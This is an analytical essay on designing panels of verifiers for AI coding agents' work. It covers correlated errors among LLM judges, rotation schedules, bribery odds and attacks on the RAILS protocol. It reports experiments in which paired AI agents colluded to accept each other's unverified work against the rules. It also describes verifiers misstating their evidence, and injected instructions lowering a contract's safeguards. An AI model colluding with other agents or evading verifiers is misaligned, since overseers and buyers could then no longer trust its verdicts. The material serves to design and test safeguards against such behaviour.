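In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases and then ran on a million random inputs. Several versions failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The team later traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds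 of fault, especially in the geometry.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 trial cases. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures traced back to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

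Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority of three failed on 131. But if the programs had failed independently, a majority of three would have failed less than once in the million inputs:

$$3 \times \left(\frac{387}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^2 \approx 0.00000045$$

Ron and colleagues also found no failures in 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two flawless programs will always outvote a faulty third.

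*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. It compared the reliability gained by voting with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of three and five programs achieved 43% and 44% of the expected gain, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt.

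These experiments studied programs that do a job rather than verifiers that check one. But verifiers rely on the obligation as the programmers relied on the specification, so an unclear clause can mislead all the verifiers in the same way.

### How much language models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. It checks whether two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer.

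| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some of the excess may arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would affect people too. The measure also doesn't apply directly to pass-or-fail verdicts, because two verifiers that both miss a defect have necessarily given the same wrong answer. For these verdicts, the useful measure is how often both verifiers miss defects in the same job.

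In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how independent nine models from seven developers were as judges. The models judged 1,000 sentence pairs from each of three datasets, mostly deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. On the main dataset, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

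Some of those "errors" are debatable, because people disagreed about many of the items too. But even on the items where at least 80% of the human labels matched, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labels, so people also share errors, though less than the models did.

Two other studies give similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel that checks labels for online shopping data, and *RoPoLL* (2026) examines panels that score written answers.

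| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, four tasks | 9 | 0.33 to 0.44 | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *RoPoLL*, three datasets | 13 | 0.49 to 0.71 | At most 2.0 to 1.4 |

The *RoPoLL* correlations appear to compare the judges' scores rather than their errors. If so, they may overstate the judges' lack of independence, because judges that all recognise good answers will give similar scores even if they make different mistakes.

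### Better models and different vendors

Better models seem to make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after allowing for shared developers and, where known, shared architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a different measure, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance given the two models' accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the increase, and its cause is still unclear.

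A more accurate pair of verifiers can let fewer defects through than a weaker pair even when its errors are more correlated, so low correlation alone doesn't justify choosing weak verifiers. If two verifiers each miss 20% of defects and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, 8.8% of defects get past both. If two verifiers each miss 5% and the correlation is 0.6, only 3.1% do.

Using verifiers from different vendors helps, but not reliably. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a smaller gap, with about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number to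 1.9.

Models sold under different brands may even be the same model. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. The models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so an operator using newer ones would need new measurements.

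### What a policy can control

| Source of shared errors | Can a policy control it? | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | Mostly | Limit the seats per base model, and exclude the agent's own |
| Overlapping training data | Very little | Combine models with scripts and people |
| Same prompt | Yes, but the benefit may be small | Have different people write each verifier's instructions |
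| Same evidence | Partly | Require evidence from more than one source |
| Sight of other verdicts | Yes | Keep verdicts sealed until all are in |
| Unclear obligation | Partly, before signing | Ask two verifiers to interpret the criteria and settle any differences |

A limit on base models works only if the registry records which model each verifier runs on. Otherwise, five owners could each register a verifier that runs on the same model and still satisfy a rule requiring different owners.

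The rule should cover the agent as well. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key, and the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the answers were known, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The pattern was weaker after controlling for accuracy, but it remained. A verifier built on the agent's base model may therefore overlook the mistakes the agent tends to make.

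Training data is harder to control because developers disclose little about it. Models may also learn from one another's output. *RoPoLL* found its highest correlation on a dataset whose reference labels came from GPT-4, and suggests that judges trained on similar scoring guidelines give similar scores.

Changing the prompt made little difference in Kohli's tests. Rewording it or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. However, all nine judges received the same new prompt each time, so the tests did not measure the effect of giving each judge a different one. *SynthAVE* suggests that the gain from doing so would be modest, since adding a new prompt contributed less than adding a new model family.

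Sealing the verdicts is the easiest measure to enforce. If two verifiers have the same error rate, but one sees the other's verdict and copies it half the time, that alone creates a correlation of 0.5. In RAILS the verifiers work separately, but the protocol also puts subtler pressure on them to conform. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose flagging verifiers whose verdicts drift away from their peers', as a defence against dishonest ones. An honest verifier that catches what the others miss would drift too. Before penalising a flagged verifier, the operator should check some of the disputed jobs to see who was right.

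### One envelope, one set of omissions

Shared evidence is a particular problem in RAILS because every verifier reads the same envelope, so they all miss whatever the envelope leaves out. If the agent changed a setting on a live server and nobody recorded it, no verifier can find the change.

At Acme, five of the six verifiers relied on the code changes. The sixth used the test log and a security scan, which came from the same hardened build machine that had signed the code changes. A fault in that machine could have misled all five verifiers whose votes counted, but the policy treats their votes as separate.

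The designers' own tests show that a panel can do little when the evidence doesn't reveal the defect. Their synthetic cases included matched pairs of jobs, one good and one defective, with the same task, fix and wording in the agent's report. None of the nine language models accepted the good jobs more often than the defective ones. The models often disagreed because some were much more lenient than others, but their disagreement didn't indicate which jobs were defective. Condorcet's theorem would not apply here even if the judges' errors were fully independent, because it also requires each voter to be better than chance.

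A policy can reduce this risk by requiring evidence that the agent's side does not control. Acme could have required a different operator to build the finished software on a second machine and submit a separate list of packages. Adding one such source could be worth more than adding several readers of the same code changes.

### Measuring independence before relying on it

An operator can measure how often verifiers make the same errors by testing them on jobs with known faults. It sends these jobs to every candidate verifier, in a form the verifiers can't distinguish from real work, and records which verifiers miss which faults. Some of the faults should come from real past failures, because a single person or model inventing all of them may overlook some kinds.

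The rate at which two verifiers agree on all jobs is a poor guide. Two verifiers that are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of jobs even if their errors are completely independent. The test should therefore count shared errors and compare them with the number expected by chance. Nogueira and colleagues do this for pairs of programs. If two verifiers miss $F_1$ and $F_2$ of $T$ planted defects, the expected number of shared misses is

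$$E = \frac{F_1 F_2}{T}$$

and the distance of the observed number, $O$, from that expectation is

$$Z = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{\dfrac{F_1 F_2 (T-F_1)(T-F_2)}{T^2(T-1)}}}$$

If two verifiers each miss 40 of 200 defects and their misses are independent, they should share about 8 misses. If they share 24, $Z$ is about 7, which is far too high for coincidence, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5. The average correlation over all pairs of verifiers is the $r$ in the effective-number formula.

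Independence needs to be tested separately for false clears and false refusals. Suppose two lenient verifiers each miss 20% of defects, independently, and never refuse good work. If half the work in a test is defective, their errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.11, because all the errors fall in the defective half.

Differences in how hard defects are to detect can also raise $Z$, since the formula treats every defect as equally easy to miss. Nogueira and colleagues therefore analyse ordinary and unusual test cases separately. The cause matters for finding a remedy, but a defect that every verifier misses harms the buyer just as much whether they miss it because it is difficult or because they share a base model.

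The number of planted defects needed depends heavily on how good the verifiers are. Kohli found that the effective number settled down after about 200 to 300 items, but those judges were wrong on roughly a third of them. Better verifiers make fewer errors, so there are fewer to compare. A common statistical rule of thumb asks for at least five expected shared misses, which means $T \ge 5/m^2$ for two verifiers that each miss a share $m$ of defects:

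| Share of defects each verifier misses | Planted defects needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 125 |
| 10% | 500 |
| 5% | 2,000 |

An operator that can't prepare 2,000 defects can instead test the whole panel, using the voting rule in its policy. If the panel rejects all 299 planted defects, the operator can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of such defects. This test measures the error rate that the buyer cares about, whether or not the verifiers are independent of one another, but it doesn't show why a panel fails. The result applies only to the kinds of defect in the test.

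Weighting verifiers' votes does not make up for a lack of independence. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement, reduced accuracy on Kohli's main dataset from 72.0% to 70.7%. At best, on another dataset, it closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

### When a weaker verifier makes the panel worse

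Choosing verifiers for their differences can mean accepting less accurate ones, and a simple majority may then do worse than its best member. Suppose one verifier is right 95% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time, all independently. The majority is right if both weaker verifiers are right, or if exactly one of them is and the strong verifier agrees with it:

$$0.7^2 + 0.95 \times 2(0.7)(0.3) = 88.9\%$$

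The buyer would be better off with the strong verifier alone. The panel would be better only if each of the other two verifiers were right more than about 81% of the time.

Kohli's panel had this problem as well as shared errors. On three of the four tasks, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, and on the fourth the panel led by only 0.2 points. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone would have improved the result on the main dataset. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, the panel outperformed every individual judge.

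Relying on the best verifier is also difficult. Kohli could identify the best judge only because the correct answers were known, and different models were best on different tasks.

The objection is strongest against majority voting. If every verifier must pass a job, adding another cannot increase false clears, however weak it is, although it can increase false refusals. A weaker verifier that detects different problems may therefore be more useful for flagging jobs than for voting on them. Its fail could send a job for closer review, but its pass would not help outvote a stronger verifier.

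## What does rotation protect against, and what does it cost?

A panel that starts out independent may not stay that way. The agent's side learns what each verifier overlooks, verifiers get used to the agent's way of working, and anyone who wants to bribe the panel has time to find out who is on it. Rotation, which replaces verifiers from one obligation to the next, is supposed to interrupt these processes.

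In RAILS, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan use rotation mainly against a verifier that colludes with an agent and lies about the evidence it relied on. Rotation moves the pair into different slots over time, which makes long-running collusion harder to sustain, but it doesn't detect individual dishonest verdicts. They also suggest rotation as a response to agents that learn to satisfy the verifiers while doing worse work. They call such measures operational disciplines, meaning the protocol does not enforce them.

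RAILS gives no rotation schedule, and the protocol's structure makes one hard to add because each verifier policy belongs to a single signed obligation, while rotation concerns a series of them. The specification has the aggregator read the rotation rules, but the aggregator's only other inputs are the current panel's verdicts and the reliability priors. Without a list of earlier panels, it can't check whether the same five verifiers judged the agent's last forty jobs. Nothing in RAILS stops Acme from naming the same six verifiers in every contract. To enforce a rule such as "no verifier that judged this agent in the past 30 days", somebody has to keep a history of panels outside the contract.

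### Redrawing the panel does not lower the average risk

If 20 of a registry's 100 verifiers are already corrupt when a panel of five is drawn at random, the panel has a corrupt majority 5.3% of the time. An operator with 100 jobs to check could use one panel for all of them, draw a new one every 20 jobs, or draw a new one for every job.

| | One panel for all 100 jobs | New panel every 20 jobs | New panel every job |
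|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one job gets a corrupt majority | 5.3% | 23.9% | 99.6% |
| Expected number of such jobs | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Chance of more than ten such jobs | 5.3% | 23.9% | 1.7% |
| Chance that all 100 are affected | 5.3% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

The 99.6% comes from 100 separate draws:

$$1 - (1 - 0.053)^{100} \approx 0.996$$

The expected number is the same in every column because each job, taken alone, has a 5.3% chance of a corrupt majority. Rotation replaces a small risk of a long run of bad decisions with a near certainty of a few. That suits a buyer with many jobs of similar size, but not one that a single wrongly accepted job could bankrupt.

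Frequent redrawing can still discourage cheating if the operator draws the panel only after the agent has submitted its work. Say the agent's owner gains $1,000 when a panel accepts shoddy work and loses $500 in collateral when a panel rejects it. An owner who knows that a permanent panel is corrupt gains $1,000 on every job. With a fresh panel each time, and assuming that every panel with an honest majority catches the defect, an attempt is worth

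$$0.053 \times 1{,}000 - 0.947 \times 500 \approx -420 \text{ dollars}$$

Corrupt majorities are just as common as before, but the owner can't save the bad work for them.

Redrawing panels also lets the operator compare verifiers. If the same five judge every job, the operator can't tell from the record whether the panel is lenient or the agent is good. If the draws are random, each verifier gets a fair sample of the agent's jobs, so large differences in pass rates suggest that the verifiers are judging differently. For example, if verifiers pass 75% of an agent's jobs on average, a verifier with that pass rate has only a 2.4% chance of passing at least 19 of 20. However, each of the 100 verifiers sits on only one panel in twenty, so it takes about 400 jobs to collect 20 cases for each. By then, two or three honest verifiers will probably look that lenient by chance. The operator can use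 the comparison to decide whose work to re-examine, but it would be unfair to expel anyone on that basis alone.

### Bribes that come after the draw

Rotation does more against an attacker who starts with no corrupt verifiers and has to win them over. If the panel never changes, bribing three of its five members decides every future job. If the operator redraws the panel from 100 verifiers each time, the same three bribes produce a majority only when all three happen to serve together:

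$$\frac{\binom{97}{2}}{\binom{100}{5}} = \frac{4{,}656}{75{,}287{,}520} \approx \frac{1}{16{,}000}$$

This supports the claim in RAILS that rotation makes collusion harder to sustain. The attacker can instead wait to learn who is on each panel and approach those people, but must then reach them before they vote.

The protection weakens if bribed verifiers return to the registry and stay bribed. An attacker who bribes one more verifier each month would raise the corrupt share of the registry from 20% to 40% in twenty months, and the chance of a corrupt majority from 5.3% to 31.4%. Fault-tolerant computer systems can use proactive recovery, which restores each server to a clean state at intervals, even if nobody has noticed a fault. An operator can do the same for a script or an AI model by reinstalling it from a trusted copy, but there is no equivalent procedure for a bribed engineer.

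### Comparing four schedules

How well a schedule resists this kind of attack depends on what it reveals in advance. In the comparison below, an attacker needs a period of 15 jobs to corrupt a verifier after learning its name, and can work on all five verifiers at once. In every schedule except the first, a verifier serves for 20 jobs on average.

| Schedule | What the agent's side knows in advance | Jobs on which the attacker controls a majority |
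|---|---|---|
| New panel every job | Who is in the registry | None, if the attacker starts after each draw |
| Fixed terms of 20 jobs | The panel and when it will change | 25% |
| Staggered terms, with one seat changing every four jobs | The panel and which seat changes next | None |
| Random intervals, with a 1-in-20 chance of a new panel after each job | The panel, but not how long it will last | 46% |

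Under fixed terms, the attacker controls the last five jobs of every 20 and knows which ones they are, so an agent that can influence its own schedule will save its worst work for them.

Staggering prevents this because the five verifiers are at different points in their terms, so the attacker never holds more than two seats at once. But a bribed minority still helps defective work get through. If each honest verifier independently misses 20% of defects, a staggered panel under this attack accepts about 26% of defective work on average, compared with 29% under fixed terms. The difference is larger at the worst moment, when the staggered panel accepts 49% of defective work and the fixed-term panel accepts all of it.

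Random intervals protect less well than their unpredictability suggests, because some panels last far longer than 20 jobs, which benefits a patient attacker. Adding a maximum term of 20 jobs cuts the attacker's share from 46% to 16%, but the average panel then lasts only about 13 jobs, so the operator has to replace verifiers more often.

A verifier policy can keep the timing of replacements secret without changing the length of a term. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) discuss outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. They distinguish periodic assessments from unannounced ones, which happen when the evaluator chooses. A verifier policy could likewise publish the registry and the maximum term but reveal each replacement only when it takes effect.

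### What rotation has done for financial audits

Financial regulators rotate both the partner in charge of an audit and the audit firm. Replacing only the partner brings in a new person but leaves the client with the same firm. Replacing the firm also ends its income from the audit, so it has less reason to keep the client happy.

| Rule | Who changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Audit partner | 5 years |
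| European Union, since 2006 | Audit partner | 7 years, with a possible return after 3 |
| European Union, applied since June 2016 | Audit firm | 10 years, or less if a member state chooses |

The EU's ten-year limit on how long a firm can audit the same company covers "public-interest entities", mostly listed companies. Member states can extend the limit to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, and to 24 if firms audit it jointly. Basioudis, Cuellar-Fernández and Garcia Lacalle write in *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation* that the rule was meant to address perceived familiarity and economic bonding between auditors and their clients. The United States has not adopted a comparable limit for firms.

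The early results do not show that firm rotation improved audits. In the Netherlands, listed companies' financial reports for 2012 to 2016 suggest that errors were more likely in the first year after a change of auditor. Audit firms also discounted the first year's fee for their larger and more lucrative clients, which may have made the problem worse. Stix's master's thesis, *The effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality*, examined EU companies from 2014 to 2018 and found no improvement in the first year, in either lightly or heavily regulated countries. As a master's thesis, it deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed study.

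The case for rotation rests more on opinion. Dutch stakeholders, including auditors, came to support a rule that was controversial when it was adopted. Other auditors thought the costs of the EU reforms as a whole outweighed the benefits.

First-year results are also a harsh test of rotation, because the new auditor knows least then. They would not show any benefit that appears later, or any that appears before the change because auditors take more care when they expect a successor to go through their files. A verifier policy can encourage that care directly by having the incoming panel recheck a few of the outgoing panel's jobs.

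The Gujarat audits show that a term limit may achieve little when the client picks the next auditor. False readings were common there while plants still chose and paid their auditors, even though a three-year limit on each audit firm was already in force. There was no comparison group without a term limit, so nobody can say whether the limit helped. A marketplace that rotates verifiers but favours those that pass the most work would give them a similar reason to be lenient.

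### When the replacement learns the same behaviour

AI verifiers allow a more direct test, because a researcher can save their history and replay it with one thing changed. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, did this with pairs of AI agents that checked each other's code reviews. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after seeing the partner's complete log, but the message channel was too small to carry a log, so the agents were required to reject every time. However, they were also rewarded for judging the work correctly, and accepting it usually earned the reward. Once both agents had accepted each other's work in two rounds, Cahyono treated them as colluding, saved their history and continued it under different conditions.

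Replacing one agent worked only when the reward had stopped. In that case, the newcomer followed the rule and never accepted unverified work, but the agent that stayed still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. While the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion if the reward had stopped, but pairs that were still rewarded began colluding again, in 12% to 79% of rounds.

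The most effective change was to make the rule possible to follow. Once the channel could carry full logs, agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. Before replacing a verifier that keeps approving work without proper scrutiny, the operator should therefore check whether the policy requires evidence that nobody can supply or rewards verifiers for passing work.

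The results are also evidence against staggered terms. With two of the three models, collusion re-formed faster when one experienced agent stayed than when both were new. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, it returned in 13 of 15 runs with one old agent and in 4 of 15 with two new ones. The third model colluded so readily that keeping an old agent made no difference. RAILS verifiers work separately, so a newcomer could not learn from an old colleague's messages as it could in this experiment. That is a good reason to keep verdicts sealed if terms are staggered. The experiment covers a single game, and its agents were bending an impossible rule rather than taking bribes, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often real verifiers would collude.

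### Replacements with the same blind spot

Human regulators often rotate staff so that overseers do not adopt the assumptions of the people they oversee. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes rotating AI overseers too, so that they do not adapt too closely to the kinds of collusion they already know. The proposal is untested, and it depends on the new overseer noticing different things from the old one.

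Rotating between verifiers does not protect against a defect that all of them miss. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) reports an experiment in which two AI verifiers, built on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, each reviewed 30 dossiers of evidence. Six were sound, and 24 had one of four kinds of visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot. Both verifiers accepted all 30, so alternating between them would have changed nothing. A short rule-based checker accepted only the 6 sound dossiers, though it had an advantage because the researchers wrote it for those four kinds of defect. Rotation should therefore switch between methods of checking as well as between verifiers, which requires a registry that records each verifier's method.

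### Lost familiarity, thin records and too few verifiers

A new verifier has to learn the system it is checking. In March 2026, a METR evaluator spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues report that, according to METR, some of these would have been "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A rule that replaced evaluators every week might have removed the evaluator before they found these weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment and warn that rotation reduces continuity and requires enough qualified evaluators.

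Rotating scripts loses nothing, because scripts don't build up familiarity with a system. An AI verifier's familiarity is stored in its memory, which can also carry bad habits. Deleting only the old verdicts or conversations, to keep the useful part, may not remove those habits. When Cahyono removed one part of the agents' memory at a time, collusion continued in eight of nine combinations of model and removed part. It would be safer to start the new verifier with no memory and give it a factual description of the system, written by someone other than the outgoing verifier.

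Rotation also means that verifiers take longer to build the records used to set reliability priors. After 200 jobs, a permanent panel member has 200 verdicts on record, while a verifier drawn from a registry of 100 has about ten. Ten verdicts are too few to judge reliability well. A verifier that is right only 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least nine of its first ten right, and would then look as good as one that is right 90% of the time. The operator can add planted test jobs to each record or combine results across clients, if the jobs are similar. Until the records are long enough, equal weights may be safer than priors that mostly reflect luck.

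The shortage of qualified verifiers may be the tightest limit. The odds for three bribed verifiers depend heavily on how many others could take their places:

| Verifiers qualified for a panel of five | Chance that all three bribed verifiers serve |
|---|---|
| 6 | 50% |
| 10 | 8.3% |
| 20 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.006% |

Rest periods shrink the available pool further. If a verifier must sit out four terms after serving one, a panel of five needs at least 25 qualified verifiers. With exactly 25, only five are eligible for each term from the fifth on, so anyone who has followed the previous panels can predict the next one. Rest periods should be short enough that there are always more eligible verifiers than seats on the panel.

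*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and the organisations that audit them. If a long break would exclude too many experts, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question instead of leading the audit. Similarly, a verifier registry could let a former colleague of the agent's developers explain the system to a panel but not vote.

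### Quietly dropping a strict verifier

Regular replacement makes it easier for a dishonest operator to remove verifiers it dislikes without being noticed. For example, half the verifiers in a large registry might be strict and miss 10% of defects, while the other half are lenient and miss 30%. If their errors are independent, a random panel of five that decides by majority accepts about 6% of defective work. If the operator removes the strict verifiers, the panel accepts about 16%. An operator that earns a fee on every completed payment might prefer lenient verifiers.

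De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that their soundness check cannot detect when a verifier is silently dropped from rotation. A lenient panel can meet the evidence floor as easily as a strict one. The operator could drop a verifier without announcing it by marking it as busy, tightening a qualification that only it fails, or repeating the draw until it is not selected. The drift detection that RAILS proposes could even give the operator a pretext for removing the verifier.

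Someone who sees only the final panels can eventually notice that a verifier is never selected. A verifier with a 5% chance of selection in each draw has less than a 1% chance of going unselected for 90 draws in a row. But in a registry of 100, about one honest verifier will have gone that long without selection by luck. The chance that any verifier is missing by luck falls to 1% only after about 180 draws, and by then the operator may have settled 180 contracts with panels it chose.

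A public log would reveal a skipped verifier much sooner, provided the operator uses the repeatable draw described earlier, with a fixed eligible list, a fixed formula and an independent random number. If the operator passed over a verifier that the formula selected, the log would show the mismatch for that job. The log should also number every draw consecutively, including cancelled ones, so that the operator cannot repeat a draw and publish only the result it likes.

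Removing the verifier from the eligible list is harder to catch, because the calculation would still come out right. The log would show the shorter list, but someone has to notice the change and ask why. Each removal should therefore carry a signed reason, and the verifier should receive notice and a chance to object before the next draw. A claim that the verifier was busy also needs checking. The rules could require the operator to publish the signed invitation, with either the verifier's signed refusal or evidence that the invitation arrived and went unanswered.

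Publishing names immediately would help anyone who wants to bribe the panel. If the operator also keeps the draw private until the verdicts are in, it can publish a fingerprint of the result first and the names later. The random number would have to stay sealed too, because anyone could combine it with the eligible list and the formula to work out the panel. Once the operator opens the record, the skipped verifier can check every draw it should have won.

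## What can defeat a panel that follows its policy?

A panel whose members are independent, fairly drawn and rotated on schedule may still release money for defective work. Someone may feed it false evidence, its members may skip the checking, or the agent may learn what satisfies them. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan concentrate on attacks against soundness, their guarantee that no payment instruction goes out on evidence below the floor. They describe one family of attacks for each of the three assumptions behind that guarantee.

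### Attacks on the evidence rules

In a FORGE-UP attack, someone passes off evidence as stronger than it is. This doesn't always require a forged signature. For example, coder-v2 could submit a genuine, attested test log from an earlier job as if it came from the Acme repair. RAILS defends against this by checking the origin of every item before the verifiers see the envelope, and by tying each signature to the fingerprint of the current obligation, so that an old log doesn't match. The attacker would then have to steal a signing key or corrupt the machine that signs.

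In a LAUNDER-BASIS attack, a verifier misstates what it relied on. Acme's AI judge could have kept its vote by leaving the agent's report off its list of evidence, and that verdict alone would not have revealed the omission. RAILS defends against this with rotation, later audits that compare the declared evidence with the envelope, and monitoring for verifiers whose verdicts drift from their peers'. These defences work only over many jobs. In the designers' simulation, the median time to catch a colluding verifier was about 547 rounds at an audit rate of 2%, and about 46 rounds at 40%. If each round were a job of Acme's size, fees would total more than $800,000 before a typical catch at the lower rate.

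The audits also can't establish which items a verifier read, because an envelope shows only which items existed. An operator could prevent the omission more directly by withholding every item below the floor from the verifiers. Acme's judge could not then have relied on the agent's report. A verifier that lists an attested log it never opened would still be hard to catch.

A DOWNGRADE-FLOOR attack weakens the contract's floor before signing. A provider might talk the client into the change without explaining what it means, or hidden instructions in a pasted task description might make the software write a weaker floor than the client intended. RAILS requires the signatures to cover the final contract rather than the description the client typed. Marketplaces are also meant to offer templates with fixed floors and to publish the signed contract before work starts so that the client can spot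 a change. These measures don't protect a client who doesn't read the contract.

### Do the three families cover everything?

The designers claim that these families are the only ways to break soundness, because the proof has only three assumptions to violate. This is true of software that follows the specification, but the specification excludes faulty software by definition. An aggregator that pays out on evidence below the floor does not count as a RAILS aggregator. In practice, someone who alters the aggregator's code or steals its signing key could order such a payment, and the payment system would have no obvious reason to refuse it. The designers acknowledge elsewhere that RAILS depends on sound keys, identity systems and settlement software.

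The contract is supposed to be fixed at signing, but RAILS lets the operator pause a job if a policy change alters the floor while the agent is working. The defences against a lowered floor all operate before work starts, so they could miss this change. Requiring both parties to sign any new floor would close this gap.

The larger limitation is that soundness doesn't cover whether a verifier's verdict is correct, so a bribed verifier doesn't need any of the three attacks. It can read Acme's attested code changes, list them truthfully, notice the unapproved package and still vote to pass the work, and the resulting payment is sound.

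The designers also exclude delay and censorship. A correct decision next month is of little use to a seller who needs the money now, and an operator can quietly drop a strict verifier without affecting soundness. Delay can also be profitable. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes TrueBit, a system that lets Ethereum programs outsource large computations. In one example, a computation decides a payment of 1,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, but the worker's deposit is only 10. The party that stands to lose the 1,000 could take the job itself, submit a wrong answer and give up its deposit to hold up the payment. The deposit should therefore reflect the amount that depends on the result as well as the fee for the job.

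### Verifiers that do not check

Some verifiers have no wish to cheat anyone but would rather not do the work. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, set out the problem, which they credit to a 2015 paper by Luu and colleagues and call the verifier's dilemma:

1. If checking deters cheating, no rational agent cheats.
2. If no agent cheats and checking costs something, a verifier does best by reporting a pass without looking.
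3. If no verifier looks, cheating pays again.

Blockchains have already had this problem. Participants who add new blocks of transactions are supposed to check earlier blocks, but checking takes time they could spend competing for the next reward. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame this dilemma for the 4 July 2015 split in the Bitcoin ledger, which temporarily disrupted the network.

*opML* (2024), a design for checking AI computations on a blockchain, models the dilemma as a game between one agent and one verifier. The table below uses invented figures and leaves out ordinary fees. A check costs the verifier $2. The verifier earns $30 for catching a cheat and loses $10 if one gets through. The agent spends $2 to do the work honestly, gains $20 from cheating undetected and loses a $90 deposit if caught.

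| | Agent cheats | Agent works honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks | Verifier +$28, agent −$90 | Verifier −$2, agent −$2 |
| Verifier does not check | Verifier −$10, agent +$20 | Verifier $0, agent −$2 |

If the verifier always checks, the agent stops cheating, and the verifier then has no reason to check. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random, at rates that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing. With $C$ for the cost of a check or of honest work, $R$ for the verifier's reward, $L$ for its loss, $B$ for the agent's gain and $S$ for the deposit, those rates are

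$$P(\text{cheat}) = \frac{C}{R+L} = \frac{2}{40} = 5\%$$

$$P(\text{check}) = \frac{B+C}{B+S} = \frac{22}{110} = 20\%$$

The agent cheats on 5% of jobs and gets away with it four times out of five.

A larger deposit doesn't reduce cheating in this model. Raising it from $90 to $200 halves the rate of checking to 10% but leaves cheating at 5%, because the verifier relies on the deposit to keep the agent honest. Cheating falls only if checks become cheaper or the verifier has more at stake. Raising the verifier's reward from $30 to $70 would cut cheating to 2.5%, but no finite reward would cut it to zero. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that no payment scheme can produce a stable outcome in which both sides always act honestly if verdicts are pass or fail, honest work always passes, and checking costs something.

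RAILS leaves verifiers' pay to the operator, so it has no built-in answer to the dilemma. A panel may also make it worse, since each member can hope that another will do the checking.

### Planted errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner reject two simple ways to pay verifiers. A fee for every check gives verifiers no reason to check carefully, and a reward only for errors found attracts nobody if errors are rare. TrueBit therefore orders the worker to submit a wrong answer in about one in a thousand tasks, and pays a jackpot to verifiers who report it.

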